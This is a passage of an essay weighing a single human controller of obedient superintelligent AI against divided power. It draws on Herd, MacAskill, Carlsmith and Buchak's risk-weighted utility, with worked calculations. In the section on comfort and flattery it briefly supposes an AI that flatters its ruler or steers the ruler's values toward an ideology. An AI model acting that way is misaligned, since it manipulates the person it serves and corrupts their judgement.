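Moorhouse and MacAskill think very different minds would converge on the same view only if something in the world pulled them towards it. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the rest. Or the goodness of an experience might be apparent to whoever has it, much as it is hard to be in intense pain without believing that you are. They see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident in it. If it is true, it will help many people who share control find the right values as much as it will help a single controller.

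### What MacAskill's estimates measure

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated the future's expected value at below 1%. Arguments about convergence and trade later moved him close to 10%, and he then lowered his estimate slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth. In *Better Futures*, he describes his views as close to a more than 80% chance that humanity survives this century and, if it does, a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones.

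These figures are expected values across every way that power might be distributed, not estimates of the chance that a controller would have the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most promising route to a mostly-great future is for some people to converge on the right view and trade with the rest. That route is unavailable under a single ruler unless the ruler happens to be one of those people, so MacAskill's estimate for a future under a randomly chosen ruler would presumably be lower.

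The direction of the changes is informative, though. MacAskill became roughly ten times more optimistic while still holding that the target is narrow. But the estimates are one person's judgement, and nobody can check them against past outcomes.

### The case for trusting a secure ruler

So far the ruler has been an ordinary person who reflects. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that obeys a single person, and argues that absolute power would itself make most rulers better. The essay grew out of a debate with a writer called cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum.

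Herd agrees that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but he blames the competition for power. Monarchs who lost their thrones risked torture and death for themselves and their families, and their advisers had strong reasons to lie to them. He also thinks incompetence has caused far more deaths under dictatorships than malice has. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and managed it only by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed in later years.

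A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could get the truth by asking. Making everyone else rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Herd thinks circumstances shape people's character more than we usually assume, and that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. He expects most rulers to improve over decades or centuries of safety, honest advice and criticism. They would have little reason to commit themselves permanently to their early views, because that would mean giving up some of their freedom.

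He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that one of the people most likely to gain control would be a truly horrible ruler at 1–10%. He stresses that he is very uncertain. He recommends concentrated power only as the least bad option if the alternative is to give many people AI that can invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI. He would prefer to delay such AI until people understood it better, and thinks control by a small group would be much better if a democratic process directed the group.

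Herd calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it overall. Such an outcome need not be mostly great, since common-sense utopia would easily pass this test but might have almost no value on a linear view. Herd still sees a substantial chance of near-optimal outcomes, because he expects reflection to lead most people to something like utilitarianism, with a large reserve for their own projects. A reader in the debate thought this prediction was far too specific, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about free parameters supports that criticism.

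The outcomes Herd considers unlikely can still decide the result. Suppose a good outcome is worth 0.1 on average and a horrible one is worth −1. At the optimistic end of his range, the expected value is

0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.089.

At the pessimistic end, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. The values assigned to the outcomes are invented, but they show that even someone who accepts Herd's probabilities may not be able to tell whether the gamble is worth taking.

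### Is generosity cheap for the powerful?

Herd's claim that a ruler could easily afford to be generous has some support in economics. Most people's selfish wants become less urgent as they get richer, while their altruistic wants may not. Suppose a ruler's utility is

1,000,000 × ln(x) + y,

where x is the number of dollars spent on themselves and y the number given to good causes. The ruler's first dollars of personal spending then count about a million times as much as a dollar given away. But after the first million dollars, another dollar for themselves is worth less than a dollar given away. A ruler with a trillion dollars would therefore give away 99.9999% of it.

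Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this reasoning for people whose selfish wants level off, but they point out that some wants don't. A ruler might want ever more copies of themselves, ever more shrines, or galaxies to collect. Billionaires' giving offers some weak evidence about how generous a ruler would be. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. As a share of what they spend, the figure may be 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income. These numbers are compatible with Herd's modest kind of good outcome, which needs only a little generosity. A mostly-great future on a linear view would need at least half of all resources to go to the best uses. Billionaires don't give on that scale, and the causes they support may not be the best ones.

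In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a 2026 debate between Herd and cousin_it, cousin_it argues that subjects do worse the less power they have over their ruler, and gives the example of King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated the Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligent AI wouldn't need anyone's labour. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and that didn't protect them. cousin_it adds that a ruler rich enough to keep people for pleasure might prefer to create new beings. Herd responds that settlers wanted the Native Americans' land, and a ruler with galaxies to spare would have no such motive.

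Nobody has ever had secure, absolute power, so history can't settle whether a single controller would have the right values. Herd says psychological research supports his view only indirectly. Experiments can give volunteers a little authority over strangers for an hour, but that is a poor model of ruling a galaxy for centuries. Neither side has direct evidence, but this is a bigger problem for Herd, because people who want to keep power divided don't have to predict what one ruler would become.

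### Comfort and flattery

Even a kind ruler might never reflect seriously. One reader commenting on the debate argued that moral progress often comes from hardship, and that people with every comfort tend to distract themselves. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and matures only if they ask to. Such a child probably wouldn't become the best version of themselves, and an adult with unlimited power might not either.

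The same reader thought Herd was relying on the fact that a ruler has plenty of time to ask for wiser values. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, it will almost certainly happen within a thousand years. But the ruler could also do something first that closes the question for good, such as altering their own mind or banning criticism. If the yearly chances of the two are a and b, the chance that the wise request comes first is approximately

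a/(a + b).

If both annual chances are 1%, the result is 50%. If the irreversible mistake is ten times as likely each year, the result is 9%. More time doesn't help, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two chances.

Flattery makes the mistake more likely. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a lone ruler may live among people who depend completely on the ruler and don't dare to argue. Herd thinks a superintelligent AI would flatter a ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember asking. But cousin_it points out that rulers have always wanted yes-men. In a footnote, Herd grants that leaders attract flatterers, tend to double down on bad decisions, and may tell their AI to flatter them.

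Honest advice might not be neutral either. The reader who imagined the three-year-old also noted that an AI could guide its ruler towards utilitarianism, Confucianism or some new ideology, and might truthfully tell the ruler that each would make them happier. Whoever designed the adviser would then bear much of the responsibility for the ruler's values.

Forethought expects that a ruler would reflect better among equals who disagree, and that most of this benefit comes from having tens or hundreds of people in power instead of one, provided that they talk to each other. An even larger group might help by including someone with a rare but important moral insight. A single ruler could make up for having no equals by asking AIs to make the best possible case for every known system of values and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought calls someone who does this a superreflector and guesses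 that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would be one, so even at the high end of that range, a ruler chosen at random probably would not be.

One risk on Herd's own list is that a basically good person makes a huge moral mistake, such as denying that conscious AIs matter, and never corrects it. A single ruler would face no independent institutions that could force a correction.

### Who would end up in control

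A single controller is unlikely to be a random member of the public. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people most likely to seize power with the help of AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, says that people willing to take over are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). He thinks the selection for such traits could be very strong, because people vary enormously in how moral they are.

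The essay *What is malevolence* reaches a similar conclusion. It says that there would be a real danger even if the people controlling transformative AI were only as malevolent as the general population, and that powerful people are probably substantially more likely than average to behave malevolently.

A rough calculation shows how much selection matters. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, and each is k times as likely as anyone else to become the controller. The chance of a malevolent controller is then

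0.01k / (0.01k + 0.99).

| How many times as likely a malevolent person is to gain control | Chance of a malevolent controller |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 50% |

Herd thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most sentient beings, and accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. If the true share of sadistic people is 1%, the top of his 1–10% range implies they are about 11 times as likely as others to gain control. That may be right, but nobody has measured the figure, and it could easily be higher for someone who takes power by force.

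Selection could also work against people with the right values. If they are a tenth as likely as others to seize power, perhaps because they have scruples about it, the chance that the controller is one of them falls to about a tenth of their share of the population. On a linear view without trade, where a randomly chosen controller would do only as well as divided control, this would make divided control about ten times better. Herd thinks good people would get over their scruples once a trustworthy AI told them that the alternative was disaster. But less scrupulous people would hear the same advice and wouldn't need persuading. The bias would be weaker if control came through an election or general agreement, and Herd notes that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative.

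Reflection may not undo the effects of selection. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus worries most about malevolence and ideological fanaticism, because people with these traits may deliberately resist changing their minds. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid doubt and treat critics as evil. Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics with powerful AI would rather force reality to fit their beliefs than give up those beliefs. They might also create suffering on purpose, so the result could be far worse than an empty universe. If he is right, Herd's hope that rulers improve with time is weakest for malevolent and fanatical rulers, whose values most need to improve.

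### Trusting only oneself

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith shows how hard it would be to find a trustworthy controller if value is as fragile as some arguments suggest. He asks why other people wouldn't also ruin the future if a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would.

One argument that a single human controller would have the right values is that humans are similar and would grow more so on reflection. But Carlsmith observes that people who worry about AI often believe that reality doesn't correct mistaken values as it corrects mistaken predictions. If so, a mind that resolves its inner conflicts could end up with any of a huge number of different sets of values, depending on small details of how it began. The same could be true of humans, whose minds are full of conflicts and start out different. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs,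 but classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one.

On this view, every other person is as dangerous to your values as an AI that maximizes paperclips, so you can trust only yourself with the future. But your own values might also change, after a book, a love affair or even a minor illness. You could therefore trust only your present self, who would have to become dictator immediately, and your values might change before you could take control.

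Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view. Carlsmith uses it to show where certain assumptions lead if they are not qualified. By the same reasoning, even your present self may not be a safe choice of dictator. If the right values are those you would endorse after reflection, you probably don't have them yet. A dictator who fixed today's values forever would lose the chance to discover the right ones, and one who kept reflecting would risk drifting away from them.

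The assumptions can be relaxed, because small differences in values are often harmless, as the earlier calculations showed, and some convergence is likely. But this creates a dilemma for the argument against pluralistic control. If a good future can tolerate more differences, more people have values that are close enough and a divided future will be better, but if it can tolerate fewer, any controller other than yourself is less likely to be good enough. To escape the dilemma, a supporter of unified control needs a reliable way to pick out people whose values are much better than average, and none of the evidence above suggests that anyone has one.

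Carlsmith suggests thinking less about whose values could safely rule everything and more about the balance of power. People have never relied on identical values to live together. They rely partly on checks that stop anyone from becoming a dictator, so they never find out what others would do in that position. He still thinks goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, but that takes much less than total control.

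A commenter added that if sharing the world with people who have different values were bad for you, ordinary population growth would be bad for you too. Yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion, even though each would have ten times the relative power. This is a good point about ordinary life, where more people also produce more for everyone. It is less convincing for someone who values the universe's resources linearly, because more people don't make the reachable universe larger.

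### Should you seek power yourself?

As mentioned at the start, Moorhouse and MacAskill resist the idea that you should seek as much power as you can if nobody else will come to share your values. Their reply compares three possibilities about who would converge under good conditions:

1. Almost nobody converges with anyone who has different preferences.
2. Humans mostly converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
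3. A fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs converge with each other.

Many people believe the second claim. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than the others, because human nature seems too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If something leads people there, it is probably a feature of the world that would also lead other minds there.

The case for seeking power is strongest if there is almost no convergence. In their example, you have a billionth of the world's power and might increase it a hundredfold over your lifetime. The future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything, which is more than your share of power because you may influence major decisions and trade with others. For broad convergence, they instead assume an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future worth 0.1 if it does. The table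 compares the two cases, with a small improvement in the chance of survival as the alternative to seeking power.

| | Almost no convergence | Broad convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value on the current course | 0.00000001 | 0.08 |
| What you achieve | 100 times as much power | Survival 0.001 percentage points more likely |
| Gain in expected value | About 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to the problem can achieve more than the improvement in the last column. If so, that person's efforts matter more in a world with broad convergence, where the best actions don't involve seeking power. MacAskill also says he would probably care less about the far reaches of the universe if there were no convergence, though he calls this reason much more debatable.

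The comparison also depends on how likely each possibility is. If you are 90% sure that there is almost no convergence and give broad convergence the other 10%, other work would have to raise the chance of survival by about 0.009 percentage points to match seeking power, nine times as much as in the table. This might still be achievable, but the conclusion is less secure for someone who is very pessimistic about convergence.

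A larger gap in the reply, which Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote, is that it doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful. Suppose someone has 0.1% of the world's power and is on course to secure 1% of the possible value by their own standards. If they could increase both tenfold, they would gain 0.09 of the possible value, which is more than the entire expected value of the future in the last column. The reply is therefore weakest for the few people who could realistically become a single controller.

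Another reply does apply to people with linear values. If a hundred equally powerful people with incompatible linear values all seek total control, each has about a 1% chance of winning. By their own standards, that chance is worth no more than the hundredth of the universe they could have had by sharing it. They also lose whatever the struggle destroys, along with any gains from trade. Seeking control makes sense only for someone with a much better chance of winning than the others, and people in such contests often overestimate their chances.

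## How much upside a risk-averse evaluator should give up

Someone might accept that a controller offers higher expected value and still refuse the gamble. How much expected value they should give up depends on why they are risk-averse, and the usual economic account of risk aversion adds nothing here.

### Counting caution twice

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function. If utility is the square root of money, for example, $30 for sure is better than an even chance of $100 or nothing, because √30 is about 5.5 and half of √100 is 5.

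A future's value on the scale from 0 to 1 already includes the evaluator's caution, so taking its square root in the same way would count that caution twice. Suppose a shared future contains 1% of the wellbeing in a best feasible future, and a cautious evaluator thinks it as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. On Forethought's definition, the shared future is then worth 0.1, not 0.01. Taking the square root would raise its value to 0.32, which means the evaluator would demand a 32% chance of a best feasible future, even though we assumed that a 10% chance was as good as the shared future.

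The definition requires an axiom called independence. If prospect A is better than prospect B, it must remain better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Anyone who satisfies this and the other standard axioms maximises expected value on a suitable scale, however cautious they are. A theory of risk therefore has to depart from expected utility to add anything to that scale.

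### Buchak's rule

The best-known theory of this kind in recent philosophy is risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak defended in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). As Buchak explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the theory adds a third ingredient, an attitude to risk, to the usual utilities and probabilities. One calculates the value of a gamble as follows:

1. Start with the value of the worst outcome.
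2. For each step up to the next-best outcome, find the probability of doing at least that well and apply a risk function r to it.
3. Multiply the size of the step by the result, and add it to the total.

For outcomes with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, this gives

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as when r(x) = x², less likely improvements get disproportionately little weight. Buchak calls people with convex r risk-avoidant.

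In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above a dull but secure job worth 4. With r(x) = x², it is worth only

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10,

so a risk-avoidant person takes the dull job.

With r(x) = x², the risk-weighted value is the average result of playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome, because the chance that two independent plays both reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. With r(x) = x³, it is the average of the worst of three plays.

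An evaluator can be this cautious without having a concave utility function. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, but it seems quite reasonable for Sheila to choose the first.

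Caution can still be counted twice if the values are inferred from which gambles the evaluator would accept. Suppose someone with r(x) = x² finds a shared future as good as a 32% chance of a best feasible future. Under Buchak's rule, the shared future's value is 0.32², or about 0.1. Anyone who recorded it as 0.32 and then applied the rule would demand about a 56% chance of a best feasible future before giving up the shared one. The values below must therefore come from another source, such as a measure of total wellbeing.

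### Break-even probabilities

Suppose that pluralistic control is certain to produce a future worth 0.1, while a controller would produce a best feasible future, worth 1, with probability q and otherwise one worth 0. The controller has the higher expected value if q is above 0.1. With r(x) = x², a risk-averse evaluator values the controller at q², so q must exceed √0.1, or about 0.316. Just below that point, the evaluator chooses a sure 0.1 over an expected value of almost 0.316, giving up about 0.216 in expected value as a risk premium.

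The table shows how large q must be for different values of the shared future and different risk functions.

| Value of the shared future | Expected value | r(x) = x^1.5 | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% |

Pettigrew regards the exponent of 1.5 as moderate. With it, Sheila would accept 35 species for sure in place of the even chance of 100. With the exponent of 2.5, she would care about the worse half of the outcomes nearly five times as much as the better half. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, speculates that a reasonable person could go up to about five times.

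The bottom row of the table shows that caution does little to defend pluralism if value is extremely fragile, because a cautious person wants to protect what they already have, and here they have almost nothing to protect. When the shared future is worth 0.0001, every evaluator in the table would accept a controller with a 5% chance of success and no chance of doing harm, whereas none would accept it when the shared future is worth 0.1.

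The reply is that fragility also makes the right values rarer, so a 5% chance may be unrealistic. On a linear view without trade, the value of the shared future equals the proportion of people with the right values. If that proportion is 0.1, a risk-averse evaluator with r(x) = x² would prefer a controller to pluralism only if the controller were about three times as likely as an ordinary person to have those values. If it is 0.0001, the controller would have to be a hundred times as likely. Extreme fragility therefore weakens the cautious case for pluralism only if there is a way to choose controllers who are much more likely than average to have the right values.

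If the controller is no better than average, even slight caution favours sharing control. Buchak points out that people with different attitudes to risk might disagree about whether to take a sure $4 or a coin toss for $10 or nothing, but nearly all would choose a long series of such tosses over a series of sure $4 payments. Dividing control is similar to playing many small gambles instead of one large one. If each person has a 1% chance of having the right values and r(x) = x², a future with one controller has a risk-weighted value of 0.0001. With a hundred people in power, it is about 0.005, and as the number grows it approaches the expected value of 0.01, which is the same however many people share control.

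### When the controller could do harm

Now suppose that the shared future is again worth 0.1, and that the controller has a 40% chance of producing a best feasible future, a 5% chance of producing a harmful one worth −1, and a 55% chance of producing one worth 0. The expected value is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. With r(x) = x², the risk-weighted value is

−1 + 0.95² × 1 + 0.4² × 1 = −1 + 0.9025 + 0.16 = 0.0625.

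The evaluator takes the sure 0.1 and gives up 0.25 in expected value. Without the chance of harm, the controller's future would have been worth 0.16, so the same evaluator would have accepted the gamble.

With r(x) = x², the rule gives a small chance of the worst outcome a weight of almost twice its probability. It gives a small chance q of the best outcome a weight of only q², so a 1% chance counts as one in 10,000. Much of the rule's effect therefore comes from discounting unlikely successes, which may surprise someone who thinks of risk aversion mainly as extra concern about disaster.

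The chance of harm also explains why a risk-averse evaluator can still favour pluralism when the shared future is worth almost nothing on the scale. The next table gives the lowest q at which the controller is better, first with no chance of harm and then with a 5% chance of a future worth −1.

| Value of the shared future | No harm, expected value | No harm, r(x) = x² | 5% chance of −1, expected value | 5% chance of −1, r(x) = x² |
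|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 15% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

When there is a chance of harm, reducing the value of the shared future from 0.1 to 0.0001 lowers the cautious threshold only from 44% to 31%. Nearly all of the remaining 31% comes from the harm. If the harmful future is worth −10, expected value favours the controller once q is above about 50%. With r(x) = x², no controller is good enough, because q would have to be nearly 99% and it can't exceed 95%. So someone who believes that value is extremely fragile can justify a high standard for the controller only if there is a serious chance of a harmful future.

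### If sharing power is dangerous too

So far we have assumed that the shared future is perfectly safe. But as the discussion of threats and races for space showed, many independent powers might also produce something terrible, which a single controller might be able to prevent.

Suppose that the shared future also has a 5% chance of being worth −1, and is worth 0.1 otherwise. Its risk-weighted value with r(x) = x² is

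−1 + 0.95² × 1.1 ≈ −0.007.

The controller's value is still 0.0625, but it is now the better choice. Any chance of this disaster above about 1.7% is enough to reverse the choice. The result is less sensitive to extinction, because an outcome worth 0 is not far below one worth 0.1. Pluralism would have to carry a risk of extinction of about 21%, which the controller does not, to reverse the choice.

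Risk aversion therefore supports pluralistic control only if sharing power is less likely to lead to disaster than giving it to a single ruler. There are good reasons to think it is. For example, ruthless people are more likely to gain absolute power, and no one can correct them once they have it. But these reasons are empirical and don't follow from Buchak's rule. A risk-averse evaluator who expected a world of many powers to end with threats being carried out could consistently prefer a single ruler.

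### Considering only the worst case

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcome. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes it as the limit of risk avoidance, which gives no weight to benefits that arise in only some cases. It values a gamble as if you played it endlessly and kept the worst result.

If pluralistic control guarantees a future worth 0.1, maximin ranks it above even a controller with a 99.9% chance of producing a best feasible future and a 0.1% chance of producing one worth 0. The rule no longer favours pluralism if both kinds of control could lead to a future worse than extinction. It then compares only their worst possible outcomes, however unlikely, and ranks certain extinction above both kinds of control.

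Buchak thinks it unreasonable to be this cautious. In her view, people have to balance prudence (making sure bad outcomes aren't too bad or too likely) against venturesomeness (making sure good outcomes are very good). Maximin gives no weight to venturesomeness. Someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident may be consistent, but they give too much weight to the worst case. Most people would say the same of someone who turned down a near-certain chance of the best feasible future to keep one worth 0.1.

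### When caution favours extinction

In the example where sharing power was dangerous, the shared future had a risk-weighted value slightly below 0, so the evaluator would have preferred extinction to sharing power. Pettigrew argues that moderate caution may lead to a similar conclusion about humanity's future in general.

In Pettigrew's model, humanity will probably have a mediocre or fairly short future. There is a one in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness, and a one in ten million chance of a billion years of misery that is exactly as bad as the happiness is good. Efforts to prevent extinction make both extreme futures more likely in the same proportion. Because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, expected utility strongly favours these efforts.

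With r(x) = x^1.5, the chance of the happy future gets a weight of about three in a hundred million, and the chance of the miserable one gets about fifteen in a hundred million, nearly five times as much. Pettigrew finds that a person with this attitude to risk should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity over one that works to prevent extinction, whatever the initial probability of extinction. With this exponent, the result fails if achievements such as art and science make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as its happiness alone.

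The result also depends on the happy future being very improbable. If the happy future had a 1% chance and the miserable future a 0.01% chance, the ratio would still be a hundred to one, but the weights would be about 0.001 and 0.00015, and the same evaluator would want humanity to survive. The result therefore applies to people who are both cautious and very pessimistic about reaching the best futures, not to cautious people in general. This may include people who think value is extremely fragile.

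Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction, and says he isn't sure what conclusion to draw. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that even a very cautious person has better options than hastening extinction, such as working against the things that might make a long future miserable, like permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. Turning a miserable future into a decent one is better than turning it into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, because people probably wouldn't agree to it, and violent methods might lead to the misery they were meant to prevent.

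The same reply applies to the choice between kinds of control. In the example where both arrangements had a 5% chance of disaster, the controller's future was worth 0.0625 and the shared future −0.007. If better institutions reduced the chance of disaster under pluralistic control to 1%, the shared future would be worth about 0.078, more than the controller's. A risk-averse evaluator may therefore achieve more by making shared power safer than by choosing between the two arrangements with their risks fixed.

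### Is this kind of caution rational?

Buchak's theory is controversial, and part of the dispute concerns a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the two pairs differ only in what happens in 89% of cases, where both options in a pair pay the same. Buchak's rule allows both choices. If r(x) = x² and utility is the square root of the number of millions, the sure million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

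Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that Buchak's theory works only when the outcomes include everything a person cares about. Winning $1 million is not a complete outcome, since the winner's life might still go well or badly. They argue that the theory has trouble explaining the usual choices once outcomes are complete. Buchak gave two answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and Thoma and Weisberg argued in *No escape from Allais* (2019) that both fail.

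This objection also affects the calculations above, because a sure 0.1 is not a complete description of a future. Suppose it is really an average of two equally likely shared futures, worth 0.05 and 0.15. With r(x) = x², the prospect is worth

0.05 + 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.075,

and the controller's break-even chance falls from 32% to 27%. Expected value would be unaffected. Nobody can list the possible futures in full, so anyone who uses Buchak's rule has to worry about how much uncertainty their categories hide.

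Pettigrew raises a different objection in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), which is that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of how valuable their options are. In the example with a 5% chance of harm, the evaluator estimates the controller's future at 0.35 and the shared future at 0.1, but chooses the shared one. Buchak would deny that averaging is the only sensible way to combine good and bad possibilities. Knowing how much someone values each outcome, and how likely each is, doesn't settle how they should trade a high chance of something decent against a low chance of something superb.

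Pettigrew also argues that expected utility can explain the same preferences if we describe the outcomes differently. For example, getting nothing after turning down a sure million might be worse than just getting nothing. If this is right, caution belongs in the values of the outcomes, and Forethought's scale already includes it. But the value of an empty universe would then depend on whether someone had gambled to get there, which is odd for an impartial measure of value.

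Another philosopher, Rachael Briggs, argues that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a useful way to simplify their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that neither critic has shown the rule to be irrational, though she accepts that their arguments reveal some drawbacks.

One such drawback is that the rule can lead people to forgo a sure gain. Suppose someone can have either 5 units of value for certain or 11 if a coin lands heads. Separately, they can have either another 5 for certain or 11 if the same coin lands tails. With r(x) = x², each bet is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75. Someone who considers each choice separately will therefore take the sure 5 both times and get 10, even though taking both bets guarantees 11. Buchak answers that people should evaluate whole courses of action, which would let them see that the two bets cancel out each other's risk.

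A single decision about who controls the whole future would avoid much of this problem, since no later gamble could offset it. But society is more likely to centralise power through many smaller decisions, and a cautious evaluator who judged each one separately could make this mistake.

These objections leave Buchak's rule as one serious option among several. Someone who rejects the rule can still refuse to gamble on a controller, either because the gamble has lower expected value than the alternative or because they think it is wrong to impose such a risk on others.

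### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Even if many attitudes to risk are reasonable for Sheila's holiday, it doesn't follow that an evaluator may apply their own to everyone's future. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

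Buchak applies the principle to climate policy. In her illustration, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of one worth 500. Limiting emissions gives them a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With r(x) = x^2.5, limiting emissions comes out better, at about −250 compared with −760. We don't know how cautious future people will be, so Buchak concludes that we should choose as if they were very cautious. With the same r, a controller with no chance of doing harm would need a 40% chance of success to be better than a shared future worth 0.1.

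Pettigrew thinks this default is too strict, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would object. He prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. In one of his cases, the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three would not, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. In the journal version of his paper on extinction, he argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule.

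Pettigrew limits his principle to choices that might harm someone. When choosing a holiday for a cautious friend, he sees nothing wrong with picking a destination that might be merely good or absolutely wonderful over one that is certain to be very good. Similarly, a ruler who kept everyone comfortable but left distant galaxies empty would lose nearly all the value on a linear view, yet might not harm anyone. In that case the principle would give no reason to insist on a sure 0.1. It would apply if the ruler might be cruel, so here too the case for caution depends on the chance of harm.

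Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If an attitude is only someone's personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, others have little reason to follow it unless they are that person's legal proxy or elected representative. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case more naturally. They also question giving cautious attitudes extra weight. An even-handed alternative would be to prefer an option only if every reasonable attitude favours it. Suppose reasonable risk functions range from x^0.5, which favours risk, to x^2.5. If the shared future guarantees 0.1 and there is no chance of harm, all these attitudes would favour the controller only if q were above 40%, and the shared future only if q were below 1%. Between those values, neither option would count as better.

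Deferring to future people is harder still, because the choice affects who will exist. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a couple can have a cautious child now, whose life will go either very well or very badly, or a bold child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child would have objected to the gamble and the bold one would have preferred it, so whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk counts against their choice. A controller able to design new minds could even create people who were glad that earlier generations had gambled, but their approval would be a poor justification for the gamble.

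Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses the numbers from the coin example to raise a further difficulty. Suppose two people can each have 5 units of wellbeing for sure, or a coin toss can give 11 to one of them and nothing to the other. If both have r(x) = x², each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather have the sure 5. But the toss guarantees a higher total, 11 instead of 10. Pettigrew's method applies a shared attitude to the total, so it chooses the toss against the wishes of both. Pettigrew accepts such results because any theory that aims at the greatest total will sometimes have them. Mogensen replies that one then can't defend the method as a way of respecting people's attitudes to risk.

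Buchak also derives a version of her view from what people would choose if they didn't know which member of society they would be. She argues that their caution would lead them to give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel objects that her approach recommends some choices that everyone involved would reject and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

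The alternative is to work out how each person would rate their own prospects, and then combine the ratings. But Mogensen argues that a person's prospects are undefined if they might never exist, and nearly everyone in the far future might never exist. One could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for people's attitudes to risk would have little bearing on the long run.

That restriction would still cover everyone alive today. Few of them would notice if distant galaxies went to waste, but all of them could suffer under a cruel ruler. Someone who wants to gamble on a controller is asking living people to risk serious harm for benefits that would go almost entirely to others. Some might agree, but they can be consulted, so nobody has to guess how cautious they are or choose for them.

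## Choosing while unsure how fragile value is

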